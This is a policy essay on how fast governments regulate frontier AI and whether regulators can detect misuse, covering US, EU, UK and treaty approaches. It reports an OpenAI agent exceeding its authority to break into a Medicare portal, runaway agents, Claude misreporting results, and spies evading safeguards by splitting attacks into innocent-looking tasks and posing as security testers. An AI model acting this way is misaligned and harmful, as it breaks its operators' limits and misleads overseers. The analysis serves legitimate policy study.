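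The closest parallel for AI would be a pause that leading developers requested and a public body then turned into binding conditions. The National Institutes of Health could impose such conditions because it funded the research. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so a government would first need a law giving it similar control over AI companies.

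## How fast governments have made rules for AI

Several governments have acted much faster on AI than they did on social media, derivatives or chemicals, partly because they have asked less of companies. Some of the more demanding rules won't apply for another year or more.

### The first rules

China was the quickest to make rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and China's internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023. The final version took effect that August. Chinese agencies can issue such measures without a vote in the legislature, which explains much of the speed. Companies also won concessions. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, while the final version asks providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy.

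California passed a safety law for large AI developers on its second attempt. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which dropped both duties. It has applied since January 2026. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

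New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds annual independent audits, and Connecticut passed narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 out of 1,134 bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association campaigns against differing state laws, so it has a reason to count generously, and its total covers AI bills of every kind.

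The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later. The Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This is a much milder exemption than the one American chemicals law gave to existing substances.

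China had enforceable rules less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, California had them in just over three years, and the EU could fine developers in a little under four. It would also be fair to count from 2020, when Critch and Krueger were already warning about catastrophic risks from AI. By that count, the EU took about six years to respond, still far less than the 15 it took to regulate social media.

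### Delays and voluntary promises

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which include hiring, credit and policing, were due to start applying in August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July, days before the deadline, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready, and industry had also pressed for relief. The delay seems similar to the one after Dodd-Frank, when regulators spent years writing rules, but here legislators moved the deadline before it passed.

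The same law contained one of the fastest responses to misuse so far, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than a year after users caused an outcry by having Grok undress people in photographs. The harm was easy to understand and hardly anyone would defend it, conditions that also helped Sarbanes-Oxley pass quickly.

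Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT.

The United States still has no binding federal law on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, including a framework under which the government evaluates models' cybersecurity risks. In late September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord required no legislation, and a company that breaks it commits no offence. It may still help, since outside auditors can find problems whether or not the law requires them. But it is least effective against the companies that most need restraining, because they can decline to sign or ignore their commitments.

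### A federal bill with little time

Congress has come closest to a binding rule with the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it would put more duties on bigger companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers:

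- Every covered developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo yearly audits.
- Those that had spent at least $10 billion, with revenue above $5 billion, would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions were good enough.

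A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to what the dangerous valley problem calls for, because it counts benefits and risks to everyone, not just the developer. If the outside body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. Before a danger became imminent, the outside body could not block a release itself. Regulations that have not yet been written would determine when a developer had to correct the faults the body found.

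The bill has made slow progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to at least two House committees on the day of its introduction. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protection against higher electricity bills from data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). By then, voters had approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Legislators seem quicker to act on higher monthly bills than on harms that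 experts predict.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote, so Democrats would need the support of four Republicans. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives if every member voted and no Democrat defected. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) therefore predicts that the new Congress will investigate, fund and delay more than it legislates. According to the National Law Review, Democrats also disagree about whether to license AI companies, charter them like banks or make them liable for harm, and many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle unless a major AI incident changes the politics.

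Congress could increase governance capacity without creating a new safety regime by giving more money to the technical staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology and attaching testing requirements to the funds. Like other bills, spending bills need the president's signature, but they are harder to veto because he needs them too. Current government funding expires on 11 December.

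Obernolte said that House Republicans hope to approve an AI bill from the summer before 3 January, when the new Congress meets, as Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in late November. According to Vedomosti, the bill gives the Commerce Department's AI standards centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That doesn't match the published summary of the FRONTIER Act, so it may be a different proposal. The annual sum is about half of what the CFTC received for 2012, when the agency was too small to keep up with derivatives.

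Meanwhile Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats might prefer it, but losing the bill's Republican author would make it harder to win over four Republican senators, let alone the president.

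### The dispute over state laws

The hardest fight is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies want one set of national rules. In July 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The administration then tried other methods. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a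 statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that none can cancel a state law.

Some states have retreated from regulating AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the Act once. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee passed it without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His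 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia later defeated a sitting senator in the Republican primary, with 69.5% of the vote.

The House bill's treatment of state laws has changed twice in six months. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broader draft, which would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year ban. Capitol Releases describes seven weeks of consultation, after which the sponsors narrowed the ban in the July bill to new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency,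 outside audits and incident reporting, the same subjects that the laws in California, New York and Illinois cover. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would override only weaker state laws and keep more protective ones in force.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a December debate in Washington at which Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, answered that inconsistent laws are costly, particularly for small businesses. He pointed to states that make websites check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. His argument is a good one for consumer rules of that kind, but it has little force against the frontier laws, because hardly any small business trains a model with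 10²⁶ operations and the state laws on frontier safety closely resemble one another.

The main danger to governance capacity is a federal law that overrides state laws but is weaker than they are or lacks staff to enforce it. Trahan's new approach largely avoids the first problem, although courts would have to decide which laws count as more protective, and companies would have strong reasons to sue.

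### Two clocks

If an AI system's capability on some measure doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year legislative cycle and ends up 64 times as high. The FRONTIER Act would need roughly two years if things went fairly well. If Congress passed it in July 2027, a year after its introduction, companies would have another year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors.

The table gives the same calculation for other rules, counting from the first formal draft to the date when duties or fines take effect. It also shows a slower doubling time of seven months.

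| Rule | Months | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative-AI measures | 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 | 45 times | 9 times |
| California, including the vetoed bill | 23 | 54 times | 10 times |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed in July 2027 | 24 | 64 times | 11 times |
| EU fines for general-purpose models | 63 | not applicable | about 500 times |

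Both doubling times come from work on METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled about every seven months on average from 2019 to 2025, and several estimates from 2026 put the recent doubling time at about four months. The faster rate would be misleading for the EU, because the period measured there begins in 2021. At four months, a law drafted for systems that can do an hour's work and taking effect two years later would apply to systems that can do 64 hours' work, or about eight working days.

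How long an AI tool can work unaided is a poor measure of how much more harm people can do with it. A criminal whose tool works for 64 hours will not necessarily find 64 times as many victims as one whose tool works for one hour. Misuse also depends on who has access, what an attack costs, how well developers' safeguards work and whether defenders use the same systems. The UK AI Security Institute makes similar estimates for hacking tasks, which are closer to misuse, but test networks usually have no security team trying to remove the intruder.

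The measures can also understate the danger. They estimate the longest task a system can finish with reasonable reliability, but one success in about twelve attempts was enough for the October hacker. METR also regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the most capable models are hard to measure this way.

A rule also doesn't have to change every time capability doubles. A duty to reduce catastrophic risk applies to next year's models as well as this year's, though fixed numbers go out of date much faster. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the responsible official to review the 10²⁶ threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, but would only allow the official to raise it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a dangerous model could in time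 fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law. A similar dependence on Congress kept the Delaney Clause in force for decades.

Slow correction is therefore a more serious problem than a slow first response. The bill would give a new Commerce Department office 180 days to write its main rules. After Dodd-Frank, established agencies had about twice that long and were still missing deadlines years later.

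### Which rules reach a harmful operator

Most of these rules apply to the companies that build models, while ordinary criminal law covers the people who misuse them. The rules can still prevent misuse if they require developers to refuse dangerous requests, monitor for abuse or cut off offenders. They differ considerably in how strictly they require these measures.

| Rule | What it asks of developers | Effect on misuse |
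|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | Act against users they find breaking the law, and report them | Direct, for services offered to the public in China |
| EU rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks | Developers must take precautions that the Commission can judge |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | Mostly disclosure, since developers choose the precautions |
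| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo yearly audits from 2028 | Shows whether developers comply |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Disclosure and audits, with outside assessment for the largest | Could lead to an emergency suspension |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Nothing a court could enforce |

Disclosure rules help somewhat against misuse. A company that has published a promise to test its models for hacking ability can get into legal trouble if it doesn't run the tests, and customers and journalists can compare its promises with its competitors'. But the rules still let a company promise very little if it doesn't want to do much.

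The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes misuse. It covers a model that gives people help they could not get publicly with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, as well as cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The hacker in the October campaign gave the agents so little direction that the attacks might count as the model's own. But to qualify, a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing known about the break-ins suggests losses on that scale.

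The bill's reporting duties are even less suited to misuse. A developer would have to report a loss of control over its model, and certain kinds of deception by the model, even if nobody was hurt. An operator's successful misuse would count as a critical safety incident only if it caused catastrophic harm or the operator had also broken into the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks, but a hundred ordinary break-ins would probably not qualify. Under the July draft, officials would therefore learn more about failures of alignment than about crimes committed with systems that followed their operators' instructions. Trahan's expanded version may change this.

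Some smaller proposals fit the October campaign better. Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their systems cause harm through conduct that would be illegal for a person. A victim such as Deere could sue a developer without showing a catastrophe. The Stop Rogue AI Act, by contrast, would set standards for how organisations track and control their own agents, which would help careful operators but not stop hostile ones.

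Rules that require developers to prevent misuse also depend on alignment research, because auditors can check compliance only if they have a reliable test of whether users can get around a model's refusals.

The developers' duties do little once a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private computer. The FRONTIER Act also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would barely address who may legitimately direct powerful systems when the government, the country's most powerful operator, is using them.

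## Whether regulators can detect and stop misuse

Breaking into company websites was already a crime when the October hacker did it, but the victims still needed someone to notice the attack, trace it to a person and cut that person off. Police and intelligence agencies do this for hacking in general. The newer AI regulators can stop a hacker only through the companies that build models. Whether they can depends on their staff, money, expertise and access to models as well as on the law.

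### Staff, money and legal powers

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the office has serious grounds to suspect a large-scale risk, it can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

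The unit that has to use these powers has 36 staff according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or 37 according to tportal. The whole office has about 145 staff, but supervising the most capable models probably needs more than 150 on its own, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Recruitment is slow, largely because of pay. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its present head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. A panel of 60 independent scientists gives the office expertise but probably helps less with the daily work of checking what companies send in.

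The UK AI Security Institute is well funded but can't order companies to delay a launch. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, but it is a research organisation inside a government department and relies on companies' cooperation. Companies may be more open with its testers because the institute can't fine them.

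The American body is the weakest of the three, although it is closest to most of the leading developers. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, reports that one director lost the job within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now runs the centre as well. The centre has stopped publishing its safety research.

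Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun informally supervising the centre's staff. Reuters, citing The Information, had already reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. In June, a House committee voted to advance a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This bill may be the source of the $100 million a year that Vedomosti described, which would increase the centre's budget tenfold.

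| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | About 145 staff, of whom about 36 supervise the most capable models | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million promised | $10 million a year |
| **Access to models** | Can demand it | Depends on companies' agreement | Depends on companies' agreement |
| **Power to halt a release** | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None | None |

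Other parts of government may have powers that these bodies lack. Dagens PS mentions in passing that American export restrictions stopped Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its hacking abilities. If so, the US government can restrict a model without CAISSI, although export rules are poorly suited to stopping domestic criminals.

### A spying campaign that Anthropic found

None of these bodies routinely sees what customers ask AI systems to do. AI companies do, which is how Anthropic detected the misuse it reported in November 2025.

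Anthropic reported that it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating. It concluded that a group backed by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions in each intrusion.

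The spies got around Claude's training by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked innocent and by telling Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security firm. Claude sometimes overstated its results or claimed to have passwords that didn't work. This slowed the spies down, and a more dependable agent would have helped them more.

Anthropic closed the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and brought in the authorities during its investigation. The public learned about the campaign about two months after the company first noticed it. Anthropic's published account gives no indication that any government detected the campaign first. That account is also hard to check. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to confirm it, and China has denied involvement.

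Closing an account stops the current attack, but the people behind it can open another account or switch to a different model. Arrests are unlikely when the hackers work for a government that wants the hacking done. Regulators could do little about that even with thousands of staff. They could, however, make sure other developers watch their systems as closely as Anthropic says it watched Claude.

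The October 2026 campaign shows how much detecting misuse depends on which model a criminal uses. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so if the hacker's agents sent their requests to a copy of DeepSeek, Anthropic may have had no way to see them.

### A breach that went unnoticed for weeks

In the Medicare breach, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending exceeded its authority and broke into an Australian government website. No one at the company wanted it to, so the breach was not misuse. The case can show how quickly a company reports an incident and how quickly a government reacts, but not whether either can control a hostile operator.

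Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then found a way into a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates below are in Australian time.

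| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has a record of the incident by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia finds the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | about 19 September | 92 |

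OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs. It then waited 29 days before emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for a day and a half. The agency took four more days to confirm the problem, and several more days passed before national officials heard about it.

Better staffing in Canberra could have saved at most nine days, because 83 of the 92 days had passed before the email arrived. A legal deadline would have helped somewhat more. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of its internal record, the period in the failed Utah bill, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier. No reporting deadline could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew it had something to report. Shortening that period would have required OpenAI to check its agents sooner or the agency to notice intruders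 on its own website.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting those affected. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. A criminal would not have sent such an email, so a similar breach by one might never be discovered.

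The damage was small. OpenAI said its agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review old records for similar incidents. CAISSI's entire annual budget would pay for less than 20 days of that review, so regulators can't realistically search the records themselves. They have to make companies do it and find some way to check the results.

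### What the authorities did next

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the office asked leading developers about security, testing by outside experts and how they monitor models after release. Monitoring matters most for misuse because it concerns what a company does when a customer turns hostile. In another set, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, it can test a model itself.

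On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about their runaway agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Europe's existing reporting duty has therefore not been enough to keep the regulator informed.

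The Commission may also lack authority over some of these incidents. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July were in a test, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* pointed out. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Courts may have to settle this. The dispute matters less for misuse, because criminals mostly use products already on the market.

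The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but had not yet said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. It also plans to question senior executives under oath (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*).

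The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so it could act against a developer that advertised precautions it didn't take. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests go on to hack someone. Eight state attorneys general filed a consumer-protection case against OpenAI in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

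None of this appears to have led to a penalty for the runaway agents yet. In late November the European Commission was still collecting information (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three months is not long for an investigation, given how long the EU's case against X took. Australia has set up a taskforce, is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and may introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

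Most of these responses concern agents that escaped their operators' control. Britain's October budget also included £40 million for a unit to investigate such incidents. The same budget put £154 million into cyber defence, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That money may do more against misuse, because a well-defended website keeps out a criminal's agent as well as a runaway one.

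### Whether company safeguards are enough

Companies can reply that their own safeguards already detect and stop much of the misuse. A developer can see a customer's requests as they arrive and close an account within minutes, while the AI Office has to write a letter and wait for an answer. Developers can also limit who gets a dangerous tool. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its "Critical" level for hacking ability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI lets only a small group use the full functions.

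The 2025 spies exploited how easily a user can pass off an attack to a model as an authorised test. This kind of restriction makes such deception harder because the company checks who its customers are before giving them access. An approved customer can still abuse the tool or lose a password to someone who will, but there are far fewer people to watch.

OpenAI chose the restriction and can loosen it. A competitor can also choose not to impose one, and criminals will then use its models instead, as makers of deepfakes did with Stable Diffusion. Safeguards for customers don't cover a developer's internal agents, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

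Europe's AI Act requires precautions against cyberattacks. But according to an open letter that Uuk describes, the strictest European duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter's signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until regulators can do that, research that makes AI systems obedient relies more on a few companies behaving well than on any government.

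Restricted access also hurts defenders. The Straits Times reported that on 22 October governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. A hospital or small firm without access to the best models has to wait for somebody else to find and fix such flaws. OpenAI decides who can use Astra's full functions, which is an odd amount of public responsibility for a company, even if it chooses well.

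A regulator with a few dozen staff could still check whether safeguards work by opening ordinary accounts, behaving as the 2025 spies did, and recording which companies notice and how quickly they respond. Shop inspectors similarly send teenagers in to buy alcohol. The tests would need clear legal authority and harmless targets. They wouldn't require anyone to read millions of private conversations, and companies couldn't pass them just by describing their precautions well.

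## What international institutions can do about misuse

A regulator's powers mostly stop at the border, but the October hacker attacked companies in four countries. The Budapest Convention of 2001, a treaty on computer crime, commits its members to outlaw hacking and to preserve and share evidence quickly. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan have all joined it, but China hasn't. If the hacker lives in China, investigators can't use the treaty to get evidence from there, and China does not extradite its own citizens.

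Differences between national rules cause trouble too, because criminals can choose a model from the country with the laxest ones.

To address misuse, an international body would need prohibitions that governments agree on, a way to verify that members comply, and consequences for members that don't. It would deal mainly with governments, which would have to police the companies and people in their territory.

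### Four earlier treaties

Governments have tried this with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and with chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Treaty | Prohibition | Verification | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (in force 1970) | All but five members must not acquire nuclear weapons | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material | The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council |
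| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | All chemical weapons | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and chemical plants | Members can suspend a state's rights or go to the UN |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | All biological weapons | None | A member can complain to the Security Council |
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Making or using listed chemicals beyond a shrinking limit | Governments report figures, and scientists measure the air | Help with compliance first, then possible loss of treaty rights |

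The chemical weapons treaty has the most useful prohibition to copy, because many chemicals, like AI capabilities, have innocent uses. Thiodiglycol goes into both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. The treaty therefore treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and amount that suit that purpose. An AI treaty could similarly prohibit unauthorised break-ins without prohibiting hacking ability, which penetration testers need. The chemical treaty also requires every member to make the banned acts crimes for anyone on its territory. That would now cover private groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, two years before the treaty took effect.

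Nuclear verification is much harder to apply to AI. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and inspectors can weigh the metal, seal it and point cameras at it. If some disappears, the accounts don't balance. But a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory of models would not reveal the theft. Nuclear inspectors have also missed secret work at undeclared sites. They uncovered most of Iraq's secret weapons programme, which ran alongside its declared sites, only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

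AI probably resembles biology more than nuclear physics. In biology, research for a vaccine and research for a weapon can look alike, and the equipment is small and common. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Negotiators worked on an inspection scheme for six years, until the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. AI companies could object similarly to inspectors who wanted to examine their models or read customers' conversations. Unlike a laboratory, however, a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of every request, which is how Anthropic caught the spies in 2025.

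The Montreal Protocol had the easiest task because a small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes became available, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists could also check compliance by measuring the air, without entering a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which governments said their countries no longer made, had been rising for about five years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Misuse of AI can't be detected by measuring the air, and often only the victims of a computer break-in can find signs of it, if they look.

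Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The computers built from them are concentrated in two countries. dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. An agency could track large chip shipments, look for the data centres that use the chips, and make inspection a condition of buying more.

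Counting chips would help to verify a limit on training new frontier models, but it would do little about misuse of existing models. An operation costing about $5,000 would not show up in the count. Governments also use access to chips against one another. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A shared inspectorate would require Washington to give up some of its control over that supply, or at least to use that control for a common purpose.

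All three weapons treaties are weakest at punishing violations. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but the Council imposed sanctions only in 2006, after North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and then tested a bomb. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and gave up the stocks it had declared. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks. Treaty members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, at least three years after those attacks.

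Enforcing an AI treaty through the UN Security Council would be especially hard because the United States and China, which develop almost all the leading models, are permanent members and could veto penalties against themselves. The treaty would have to rely on something closer to the methods of the Montreal Protocol, under which members get trade and practical help if they cooperate and risk losing both if they don't.

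Imperfect treaties can still achieve a lot. By 2023, OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. But treaties can take more than a decade, which is also ordinary for domestic rules. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years after scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect about seventeen years after formal work on it began in Geneva.

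### Talk, advice and binding power in 2026

The United Nations now has one body that gives advice about AI and another for discussing it. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the difficulty the panel found policymakers facing, which amounts to Collingridge's dilemma. The panel counted more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide (WAM, *AI moving faster than governments can keep up*, 2026) and found that people rarely test whether they work.

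The UN's AI panel covers misuse, including criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks, but can't order anyone to prevent it. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory and says a fuller report is expected in 2027. The panel's co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, said in UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that the world lacks the right tools for governing AI, both nationally and internationally.

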